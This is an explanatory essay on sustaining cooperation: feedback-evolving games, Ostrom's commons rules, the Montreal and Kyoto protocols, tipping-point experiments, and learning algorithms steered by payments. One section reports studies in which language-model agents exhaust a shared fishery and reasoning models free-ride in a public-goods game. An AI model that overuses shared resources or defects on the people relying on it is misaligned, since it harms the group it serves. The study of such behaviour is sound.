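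The benefit of fast feedback is clearer in models where an organiser adjusts the reward for cooperating. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback* (Wang and Fu, 2020), a review, describes a crowdsourcing project whose organiser raises the return to contributors when there are few of them and lowers it when there are many. Contributors and free riders can coexist stably only if the reward adjusts fast enough. In a related model in the review, faster feedback also enlarges the basin of attraction of the stable states.

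In *Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks* (2022), Jiang, Wang and colleagues calculate the minimum speed at which the organiser must react. For groups of four with one set of parameters, it is 0.29 if each extra contributor adds less than the last, 0.44 if each adds the same, and 1.06 if each adds more. The organiser must therefore react fastest when cooperation is most productive. Even when the organiser reacts fast enough, universal free riding remains an attractor, so a project that starts with too few contributors still fails.

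### Who interacts with whom

Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations*, put the model of Weitz and colleagues on a network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. When defecting is always better for the individual if the resource is full, and cooperating is always better if it is empty, their symmetrical payoffs lead to endless cycles whatever the number of neighbours.

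They also reversed the incentives, so that a full resource rewards cooperation and an empty one rewards defection. The system then has two attractors, a full resource with everyone cooperating and an empty one with everyone defecting. Having more neighbours enlarges the full state's basin of attraction if cooperators restore the resource quickly relative to how fast defectors degrade it, and shrinks the basin if they restore it slowly.

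Judging by the equations, this seems to be another effect of relative speed. With the payoffs used in the simulations, behaviour changes 2.5 to 4 times as fast when people have three neighbours as it does in a fully mixed population. People with few neighbours therefore settle on cooperating or defecting before the resource has changed much, and the outcome depends mainly on whether the resource began more than half full. When people have more neighbours, the resource has more time to change before they settle, which helps only if it tends to recover.

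Resources can also differ from place to place. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) simulated a prisoner's dilemma with local resources and found that the system reached equilibrium instead of oscillating when the resources updated fast enough.

### Payoffs that follow cooperation directly

Sometimes a norm or a reputation system changes, rather than a stock of fish. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (Quetti, Civilini and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves out the resource and makes the payoffs depend directly on the share of cooperators. If more cooperation makes defecting more tempting, the population can settle at a mix that would be unstable under fixed payoffs. In one example, it settles at 34 per cent cooperators, where the payoffs are those of a stag hunt. If the payoffs then stopped changing,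 34 per cent would be a tipping point.

This stability depends on payoffs responding promptly to the level of cooperation. If they lag by more than about 4.2 units of time, the same population cycles. If payoffs follow the square of the share of cooperators, so that the temptation to defect grows slowly at first, the steady level of cooperation rises from 34 to 62 per cent. A platform that withdraws its rewards for good behaviour as soon as the behaviour becomes common may therefore end up with less of it.

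When more cooperation makes cooperating more rewarding, the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, studied a model that, for one set of payoffs, reduces to the driving game's equation, with a threshold of one half. With the same payoffs on a square grid where people imitate their four neighbours, starting shares only slightly above 10 per cent were enough to reach full cooperation, because clusters of cooperators could grow. But with a stronger temptation to defect, cooperation on the grid stayed at about 15 per cent or less, whereas a well-mixed population that starts above 40 per cent settles at one half.

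### What Ostrom found

All these models take the rules as given, but the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who made their own. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared failed commons with ones that had lasted for generations, including Swiss alpine pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals. The lasting ones shared several features. Users, or people accountable to them, monitored the resource and each other. Penalties started small and rose for repeated or serious offences. Most of the people affected by the rules could help change them, and the rules suited local conditions.

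Monitoring and sanctions change the payoff difference in the first equation. If defectors lose f on average, whatever the state of the resource, then L₀ and F₀ rise by f while L₁ and F₁ fall by f. In the oscillation example, the swings stop once f exceeds one sixth. The resource then settles at ⅔ + f, so it is 87 per cent full when f = 0.2 and completely full when f reaches one third. In the collapse example, f has to exceed 1 before anyone gains by leading a recovery.

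The average penalty is the fine times the chance of being caught. A village that catches one offence in ten needs a fine of 3.3 to bring the average penalty to one third, while one that catches half needs only 0.67. Good monitoring therefore makes mild penalties workable. A graduated scale of fines raises f mainly for people who keep defecting, and penalizes someone who makes one mistake only lightly.

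Someone also has to do the monitoring. If the burden falls only on cooperators, it lowers L₀ and can undo part of the benefit. The communities Ostrom studied kept this burden small. On canals where farmers took water in turn, the next farmer in line had a strong reason to watch the one finishing. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for putting too many cows on the summer pasture kept half the money.

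Local rule-making can change more of the model's terms. Törbel allowed each household to send only as many cows to the alpine pasture as it could feed through the winter. Such a limit reduces the damage each defector does, which raises θ. It also reduces L₁ and F₁, the gains from joining a rush. Users who meet often and can change the rules may also shorten the delay before payoffs respond. Ostrom did not measure the model's terms, so these links are plausible interpretations.

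In 2010, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies of community resource management and found that the evidence broadly supported Elinor Ostrom's design principles. It is hard to tell from such studies whether a resource was managed well because of a rule or because the community was already able to agree on one.

Rules also cannot make up for a resource that hardly grows. Wang and Fu describe a model in which harsh punishment makes people cooperate, but a depleted resource with very limited growth still fails to recover. Sarkar (*Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons*, 2023) modeled a fishery in which institutions inspect and punish, and still found an oscillating tragedy of the commons. Sarkar concluded that institutions need to pay special attention to the stock's own growth rate.

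### Language-model agents that share a lake

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which agents run by large language models share a resource and can talk about how to use it. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. A run counts as survived if the stock lasts 12 months.

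Each agent can take 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If each takes 11, the lake holds 90 tons at the start of the second month, 70 at the start of the third and 30 at the start of the fourth, and the agents empty it that month. The decline is hard to notice early because a lake that is 90 per cent full still looks healthy.

Most of the models Piatti and colleagues tested exhausted the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents overused the resource less when they could communicate, and they also did better when a prompt told them what would happen if everyone caught more than a certain amount. This suggests that many agents failed because they did not work out how their catch would affect the group over time, rather than because they knowingly chose to overfish. In terms of the equations, they responded to this month's payoff and ignored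 their effect on n.

Curvo and colleagues repeated the main experiments in 2025 and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. Large models could sustain the resource with or without the prompt about everyone's behaviour, while smaller ones failed without it. In groups that mixed models, the stronger ones could lead the weaker ones to behave more sustainably. Far more capable models have appeared since both studies, so a survival rate of 54 per cent does not predict how current agents would do.

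However, greater capability may not be enough to sustain a shared resource. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents contribute to a common fund and choose between a group that let members reward and punish each other and one that did not. Some conventional models kept contributions high, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 often contributed little. The game has no resource that can run out, so it tests willingness to cooperate rather than foresight. But an agent able to calculate the sustainable catch can also work out that it would gain by taking slightly more, so monitoring and sanctions are still needed, as they were in Törbel.

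## The Montreal Protocol as a treaty that sustains itself

The villagers Ostrom studied could fine a neighbour who took too much, but no authority can fine a country that refuses to sign a treaty. An international agreement therefore lasts only if each member does better by staying in it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has lasted for decades and now includes every country in the United Nations.

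### Why environmental treaties tend to be small or shallow

Suppose ten identical countries share an atmosphere. Each can cut its pollution at a cost of 2.5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. A country that cuts alone loses 1.5, so no country cuts and each gets 0. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

Suppose some of the countries sign a treaty, and the members do whatever is best for them as a group. With two members, each would get −0.5 from cutting, so they don't cut, but with three, each gets 0.5, so they do. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop cutting and the leaver's payoff falls to 0, so all three stay. But a fourth country gets 3 by staying out and only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining, so the treaty stops at three members. The ten countries together gain 22.5 out of a possible 75.

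A treaty is self-enforcing if, as here, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If each cut cost 9.5 instead, cutting would be worthwhile only with all ten members, so all ten would stay, but each would gain only 0.5. Using two more general models, Barrett (1994) similarly concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing treaties can do little to improve on what countries would do without them.

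The members could threaten to stop cutting if anyone left. With ten members and a cost of 2.5, nobody would believe the threat, because the other nine would still get 6.5 each by continuing to cut. A large treaty therefore needs a punishment its members would be willing to carry out.

### What the 1987 protocol added

The protocol first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals called halons. CFCs were then common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. Countries had to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Four other features of the protocol changed countries' incentives to join.

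The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. A country that ratified early therefore didn't risk having to cut alone. The treaty met this condition, and LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* lists 1 January 1989 as the date it took effect.

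Members also had to restrict trade with non-members. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required them to ban imports of the original controlled substances from these countries starting on 1 January 1990. Further rules covered exports, and products such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. Members could exempt a non-member that proved it was keeping to the limits, so the ban penalised free riding rather than non-membership as such.

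Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to comply. In 1990, members also agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They set its first budget at $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Finally, the protocol includes a process for revising its limits. Expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority of members can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, without each country having to ratify the change. In 1990 the members replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. The treaty could therefore start with modest limits, which made it easier to join, and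 tighten them later.

### How a trade ban creates a tipping threshold

To see what a trade ban does, suppose a country gains 0.5 from each country it trades with, and every treaty member cuts its pollution. Without a ban, each country trades with all nine others. With a ban, members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. The table shows the payoffs for a country deciding whether to join.

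| Other countries in the treaty | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 13.5 | 12 | 9 |

Without the ban, staying out is always better by 1.5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With the ban, the advantage of joining is m − 6, where m is the number of other members. The game then has two strict equilibria, one where nobody joins and one where everybody does, with a tipping threshold at m = 6. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes the Montreal Protocol in the same way. In its account, if countries would lose more from losing trade than they would gain from free riding, each wants to join, provided it is confident that the others will.

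The condition for entry into force helps to provide that confidence. Suppose the treaty and its ban take effect only once eight countries have ratified. Ratifying has no effect until then, and afterwards each member does better inside the treaty than outside it. Ratifying therefore never leaves a country worse off, whatever it expects the others to do.

Payments lower the threshold further. If each country receives 1 for joining, joining becomes as good as staying out when five others have joined, instead of six. A stronger trade ban also lowers the threshold, but never below half of the other countries, because a small group that refuses to trade with the majority mostly isolates itself. If trade with each country were worth less than about 0.17, the ban would be too weak, and staying out would be better even when all nine others had joined.

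Members also lose some trade under a ban, so they need a reason to enforce it. With CFCs, the reason was that factories could otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their CFCs back to members, undoing the cuts and taking business from the members' own producers. Once every country has joined, there are no non-members left to punish.

### Participation and the ozone layer

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer recovers slowly because the chemicals stay in the air for decades. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, their level over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. The 2022 scientific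 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. The next assessment's full report was due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. Unusual weather then made the 2026 hole the largest in a decade. The atmospheric scientist Paul Newman estimates in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that that hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak.

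The protocol's limits exempt chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators expected such use to decline and only 0.5 per cent to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study that found this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent leaks. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

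The treaty has also expanded to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals. HFCs do not damage ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the 2016 Kigali Amendment, countries agreed to cut them by about 80 per cent by 2047. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The amendment's own ban on trade with non-members doesn't start until 2033, so payments matter more until then. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that the Multilateral Fund would need at least $1.23 billion for 2027–2029. Governments agreed on $695 million, down from a record $965 million for 2024–2026. Nearly half of the $695 million is left over from earlier years.

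### The unexpected CFC-11

A treaty also has to deal with members who break its rules. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, once a common ingredient in foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so someone was probably making it illegally.

Scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Campaigners had already found foam makers there who admitted using the chemical. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise. Other members did not have to restrict trade with China, although the protocol allows them to suspend the rights of a member that breaks the rules.

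Discovering the violation took about six years and depended on atmospheric measurements rather than countries' own reports. Researchers could locate much of the source because monitoring stations were downwind of it. Many regions, especially in the Global South, have few stations, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that governments at the November 2026 meeting could not agree on how to add more. They also discussed a persistent gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, and the higher amounts found in the air. In their decision, they asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily.

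### What the Kyoto Protocol lacked

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries. It had a condition for entry into force but did little to make joining worthwhile.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to take effect | 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption | 55 countries, including industrialised ones with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |
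| Penalty for staying out | Restrictions on trade in the controlled chemicals | None |
| Developing countries | Limits after a delay, with costs paid | No limits |
| Penalty for members who miss their limits | Possible loss of treaty rights, including trade | Make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent |
| Tightening existing limits | Two-thirds majority can bind all members | New limits bind only countries that accept them |

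The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Canada was far above its emissions limit when it announced its withdrawal in 2011, and it escaped the penalty by leaving. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that tighter limits alone would not have repaired Kyoto, because a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance.

Adding a trade ban to a climate treaty would be harder, though. If each country's cut costs 8.5 instead of 2.5 in the example, all ten still gain by cutting together. But trade with each country must be worth more than 0.83, five times as much as before, to keep the last country from leaving. Members would also lose more by enforcing the ban. Barrett doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate, and recommends separate but linked agreements, for example on individual gases.

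The 2015 Paris Agreement lets countries set their own targets and has no penalty for leaving. The United States left in January 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. That year's UN climate talks ended without agreement on the "pact" described in Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

### Did cheap substitutes matter more?

Another view is that Montreal succeeded mainly because CFCs were an easy problem. A few large companies made most of them, and those companies could profit from selling the substitutes. The largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A US government analysis from that period estimated that complying would cost the country roughly $20 billion, and that cutting CFCs would bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country cut, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.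 In the example, this corresponds to a country that gains more than 2.5 from its own cut and so needs no treaty. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts made in the late 1980s looked largely voluntary, since many countries cut more than the protocol then required.

This explains the first cuts by rich countries well. It explains less well why countries such as India and China joined, since they expected to need many more refrigerators and had much less to gain at first from giving up CFCs. India had said it would not join without financial help. Substitutes were also cheap partly because of regulation. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when there seemed to be no market, and resumed in 1986 as international limits became more likely.

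Low costs and good treaty design also reinforced each other, since a moderate trade ban is enough only if cutting ozone-depleting chemicals is cheap. The treaty's success therefore doesn't show that the same rules would work where cuts are expensive. We also can't tell from the history how much the trade ban contributed compared with the payments, because most developing countries joined while both were in place or on the way.

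### A danger whose threshold is known

Fear of a disaster might enforce an agreement without a trade ban. If countries know exactly how much pollution would cause a catastrophe, each has a strong reason not to push the total past that amount. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in this case nature itself enforces the agreement.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea in 2012 with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played once for real money in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips for €0.10 each and ten more for €1 each. Everyone in the group received €0.05 for every chip bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

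If everyone buys 15 chips, each player spends €6, earns €7.50 from the chips and avoids the loss. A player who buys 14 instead saves €1 but loses €15. If nobody else buys any, however, one player cannot reach 150 alone and does best to buy none. This makes it a coordination game like the stag hunt, except that players can talk first.

Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold of 150 chips. In each of the other two, one player bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. When the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, average contributions fell from 151 to 77. One group reduced the chance of disaster to 93 per cent, and the other nine did not reduce it at all. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, the results were about as bad.

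### Why an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation

When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip bought within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip also pays €0.05, for a total of €0.20. This is much less than the €1 price of an expensive chip. But the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they would do best to buy 200. If everyone bought 20 chips, a player who gave up the ten expensive ones would save €10 and lose only €2 on average. Cheap chips alone can't reduce the risk, since the ten players can buy only 100 of them, which is the bottom of the range.

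More generally, if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This exceeds €1 only if R is less than 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges with 100 students for each.

| Possible thresholds | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Result for ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
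|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 were certain to avoid it, 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None avoided it | 18% |

The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment, so they probably come from the same groups. The new evidence is in the three middle rows, where cooperation collapses between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the calculation predicts.

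Uncertainty about the threshold also made it harder for players to trust one another. When they knew the threshold, they mostly proposed exactly 150 and kept their pledges, because each could see that the others had good reason to keep theirs. When it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, they proposed more, 166 on average, and used proposals and pledges mainly to persuade others to contribute. In a related experiment in Magdeburg, cooperation was worst when players did not know how likely each threshold was, but early signs of willingness to contribute helped.

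Real governments negotiate repeatedly, differ in wealth, and have much more than €15 at stake, so the exact dividing line won't apply to them. But the calculation applies to any shared danger with an uncertain threshold, such as the collapse of a fish stock, and perhaps to agreements on AI development. In such cases, a treaty can add a penalty that doesn't depend on where the threshold is. For example, a country that stays outside the Montreal Protocol loses trade however much ozone remains.

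Better science could also help, but only if it narrows the uncertainty enough. In the experiment, cutting the range from 100 chips to 30 still left all ten groups on course for disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of a tipping point tend to come late, when countries may have few options besides adapting or trying to cool the planet artificially.

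## Learning players that may never settle, and payments that steer them

The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments chose only once. Algorithms that set prices, route traffic or bid for advertising may choose thousands of times a day, each adjusting to what the others have done. They may settle at an equilibrium or cycle indefinitely. Several broad kinds of learning rule fail to reach equilibrium in some games. But a designer who can pay the players can often move them to a chosen equilibrium, at an average cost per round that shrinks towards zero.

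### Averages that settle while play keeps moving

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each shows heads half the time.

Let x be the matcher's chance of showing heads and y the other player's. Heads earns the matcher 2y − 1 on average and tails earns 1 − 2y, so the advantage of heads is 4y − 2. For the other player it is 2 − 4x. If each player's chances follow the replicator dynamic:

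rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

rate of change of y = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x)

Along any path, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant because the effects of the changes in x and y cancel out. Play therefore follows a closed loop around the equilibrium. If the matcher starts at 90 per cent heads and the other player at 50, each player's chance of heads swings between 10 and 90 per cent for ever.

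The averages still match the equilibrium. The first equation implies that ln(x/(1 − x)) changes at the rate 4y − 2. After a full loop, x returns to its starting value, so 4y − 2 averages zero over the loop and y averages one half. The same argument works for x.

A more general version of this result uses regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. Suppose the other player shows heads in 60 rounds out of 100. A matcher who always showed heads would have earned 60 − 40 = 20. If the matcher earned only 5, the regret is 15, or 0.15 per round. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret falls towards zero whatever the others do. Several simple algorithms achieve this, and their total regret after T rounds grows about as fast as √T.

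In matching pennies, if both players' average regret is at most r, each player's frequency of heads is within r of one half. The matcher could have earned an average of twice the distance between the other player's frequency of heads and one half by always showing the same side, and the same holds for the other player. The players' actual earnings add up to zero, so these two amounts add up to at most 2r.

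Average play can settle even when actual play does not, just as a traffic light that stays green in one direction all morning and in the other all afternoon gives each direction half the time. No-regret learning also guarantees less in games where one player's gain need not be the other's loss. In these games, average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of play in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action, and many of these are not Nash equilibria.

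### Why only strict equilibria attract these learners

Many no-regret algorithms belong to a family called follow the regularized leader. The player scores each action by what it would have earned so far, then chooses the mix of actions with the highest average score minus a penalty for lopsided mixes. The penalty stops the player from jumping to whichever action is slightly ahead. One common penalty gives the replicator dynamic in continuous time and the multiplicative weights algorithm when play happens in rounds.

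According to *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), Lampros Flokas, Angeliki Giannou and their co-authors showed in 2020 and 2021 that, in almost all games, no equilibrium in which any player randomises is an attractor for any rule in this family. That leaves only strict equilibria as possible attractors, because in almost all games an equilibrium in which no player randomises is strict.

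At a strict equilibrium, the best action's lead grows every round, so deviations die out. At a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player uses earn the same, so only the other players' responses can bring a player who deviates back to the original mix. In matching pennies, those responses keep play going around the loop instead. The even split on the tolled bridge was stable because the mix was a division of one large population, and extra drivers on the bridge slowed it for that same population.

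A designer should therefore avoid relying on learners to randomise. Suppose smuggling a container through a port earns 1 if nobody inspects it and loses 3 if someone does. Smuggling then pays when inspectors open fewer than a quarter of containers. If inspectors also learn, they inspect less when they find nothing, and smuggling returns. If the law instead fixes the inspection rate at 30 per cent, smuggling loses 0.2 on average, so honesty is strictly better. Inspections are still random, but neither side has to learn how to randomise.

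### Players who know only their own payoffs

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each player adjusts based on everyone's current behaviour and their own payoffs, but not on others' payoffs. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that run in continuous time and have no memory of earlier play. It also requires small deviations from the equilibrium to die out exponentially.

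Matching pennies illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the other player shows heads half the time, so the matcher is indifferent. Whatever mix the matcher is using, some payoffs for the other player would make this pair of mixes the only equilibrium. With those payoffs, a successful rule must leave the matcher's mix unchanged. The matcher's rule doesn't depend on the other player's payoffs, so it must also leave the mix unchanged in the original game.

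The matcher's deviations therefore never shrink by themselves, and neither do the other player's. The diagonal entries of the Jacobian, which give each player's effect on their own rate of change, are both zero. The eigenvalues have the same sum as these entries, so they also add up to zero and cannot all have negative real parts.

With two players, this still allows endless loops. Hart and Mas-Colell's example has three players. If three players are arranged in a ring and each cares only about the next one's action, the eigenvalues are the three cube roots of one number. Unless that number is zero, at least one root has a positive real part, so some deviations grow.

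A designer can get around this limit by telling players about each other's payoffs or by choosing a game with helpful structure, such as a potential game. Adding randomness to the learning rule also helps. Milionis and colleagues note that in 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell found a randomized uncoupled rule that almost certainly reaches an approximate equilibrium.

### A game whose equilibria form a ring

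Milionis and colleagues found a different limit, which applies even if the players know everything about the game. Their example comes from a 1986 paper by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

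Six cells are equilibria, and they form a circuit: top left, top right, middle right, middle centre, bottom centre, bottom left, and back to top left. Each step changes only one player's choice, and that player is indifferent between the two cells. Any mix of two consecutive cells is therefore also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed ring.

The theorem concerns deterministic, continuous rules that depend only on the current state. A state is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it under the rule with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. Milionis and colleagues count a rule as converging to equilibrium only if its chain recurrent states are exactly the game's equilibria. They prove that no such rule converges to equilibrium in the ring game.

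The proof uses topology. If the chain recurrent states were exactly the ring, the entire ring would have to be the attractor for the whole space of possible mixes. The rule would then continuously shrink a space with no hole into a shape that has one, which is impossible. For the same reason, no smooth flow on a plate can have the entire rim as the attractor of the whole plate.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the definition of convergence is demanding. Even in this game, a rule can send everyone straight to one chosen equilibrium. But if the other equilibria are rest points, a nudge can push play off the ring and across to the chosen equilibrium, and more nudges can carry it back round the ring. States off the ring are then chain recurrent as well, so the rule fails the definition. The theorem therefore rules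 out a strong kind of convergence, but it doesn't prove that every rule leaves some players permanently out of equilibrium.

The ring also depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost no game has. Milionis and colleagues show that without such ties, there is always a rule that meets their definition. To use this rule, someone must first find an equilibrium. The players then move straight toward it, at a speed proportional to what they could still gain from best replies.

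The difficulty remains for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and that amount is at most about 0.09, the approximate equilibria of the ring game form a thick ring. Small enough changes to the payoffs reduce the exact equilibria to isolated points but leave the thick ring in place, so the same impossibility holds for a whole range of games.

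### How hard it is to compute the next step

A learning rule is of little use if players cannot work out what to do next. Biggar and colleagues call a rule locally tractable if the time to compute each step grows no faster than some power of the game's size. Play under such a rule may still take an enormous number of steps to converge.

Their results depend on standard beliefs about which problems are hard. P is the class of problems that computers can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. PPAD is a class of search problems, and finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest of them. Most computer scientists believe that some PPAD problems are outside P.

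| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If a rule that goes straight to one equilibrium is locally tractable in all games, then P = PPAD | Theorem |
| If a second rule, which divides the space into slabs and heads for a different equilibrium in each, is locally tractable in all games without ties, then NP = RP | Theorem |
| If a locally tractable rule converges in all games and has a Lyapunov function that is also easy to compute, then PPAD = CLS | Theorem |
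| If any locally tractable rule converges in all games, then P = PPAD | Conjecture |

The first proof is short. One step of the straight-line rule gives the direction of an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues show that a computer can quickly search a line for equilibria. So if the step were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would be easy too.

For the slab rule, the search starts at a random point and follows the direction of the next step. If there is an equilibrium on that line, it is almost certainly the game's only one. Telling whether a game has only one equilibrium is as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Few researchers believe that NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could solve all of these problems quickly.

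The third theorem covers many more rules. With an easily computed Lyapunov function, every step in the search for equilibrium would make measurable progress. The complexity class CLS contains the PPAD problems that can also be framed as this kind of search, and researchers generally believe that some PPAD problems fall outside it. A designer should therefore not expect to find a practical rule that works for all games and has a practical proof of convergence.

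The conjecture is harder because a rule might take so many steps that its early steps don't reveal where it will end. Biggar and colleagues model a proof as a series of questions about the rule's next step from different points. They show that if P and PPAD differ, no proof of this kind can succeed.

### Paying the players to reach a chosen equilibrium

All three limits apply to a single rule that has to work in every game, but a designer who can change the payoffs only has to make one game work.

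In the stag hunt, hunting stag earns 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 3. Suppose the designer promises to pay 3.1 to anyone who hunts stag while the partner hunts hare. Hunting stag now earns 4 or 3.1, so it is better whatever the partner does, and all-hare is no longer an equilibrium. Once both hunters choose stag, the designer pays nothing, but the promise has to stay in place.

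No-regret learners must then nearly always hunt stag. Each time a hunter chooses hare, stag would have earned at least 0.1 more, so the hunter's regret against always hunting stag grows by at least 0.1. If that regret is at most 200 after 10,000 rounds, the hunter has chosen hare at most 2,000 times. The table shows the worst case for different payments with the same limit on regret.

| Payment to a lone stag hunter | Smallest advantage of stag | Most times each hunter chooses hare | Most the designer pays each hunter |
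|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 6,200 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 1 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 1 | 200 | 1,200 |

The best of these payments is 4, exactly what the stag hunter loses when the partner chooses hare. Smaller payments leave the learners undecided for longer, and larger ones don't increase stag's smallest advantage over hare. If regret grows like √T, the limits on hare choices and total payments are ten times as high after a million rounds as after 10,000, but the limits on the average per round are a tenth as high.

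*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) extends this method to any equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The designer compensates players who follow the target when others don't, and adds a small bonus for following it. The bonus is necessary because compensation alone would leave some players indifferent if the target isn't strict.

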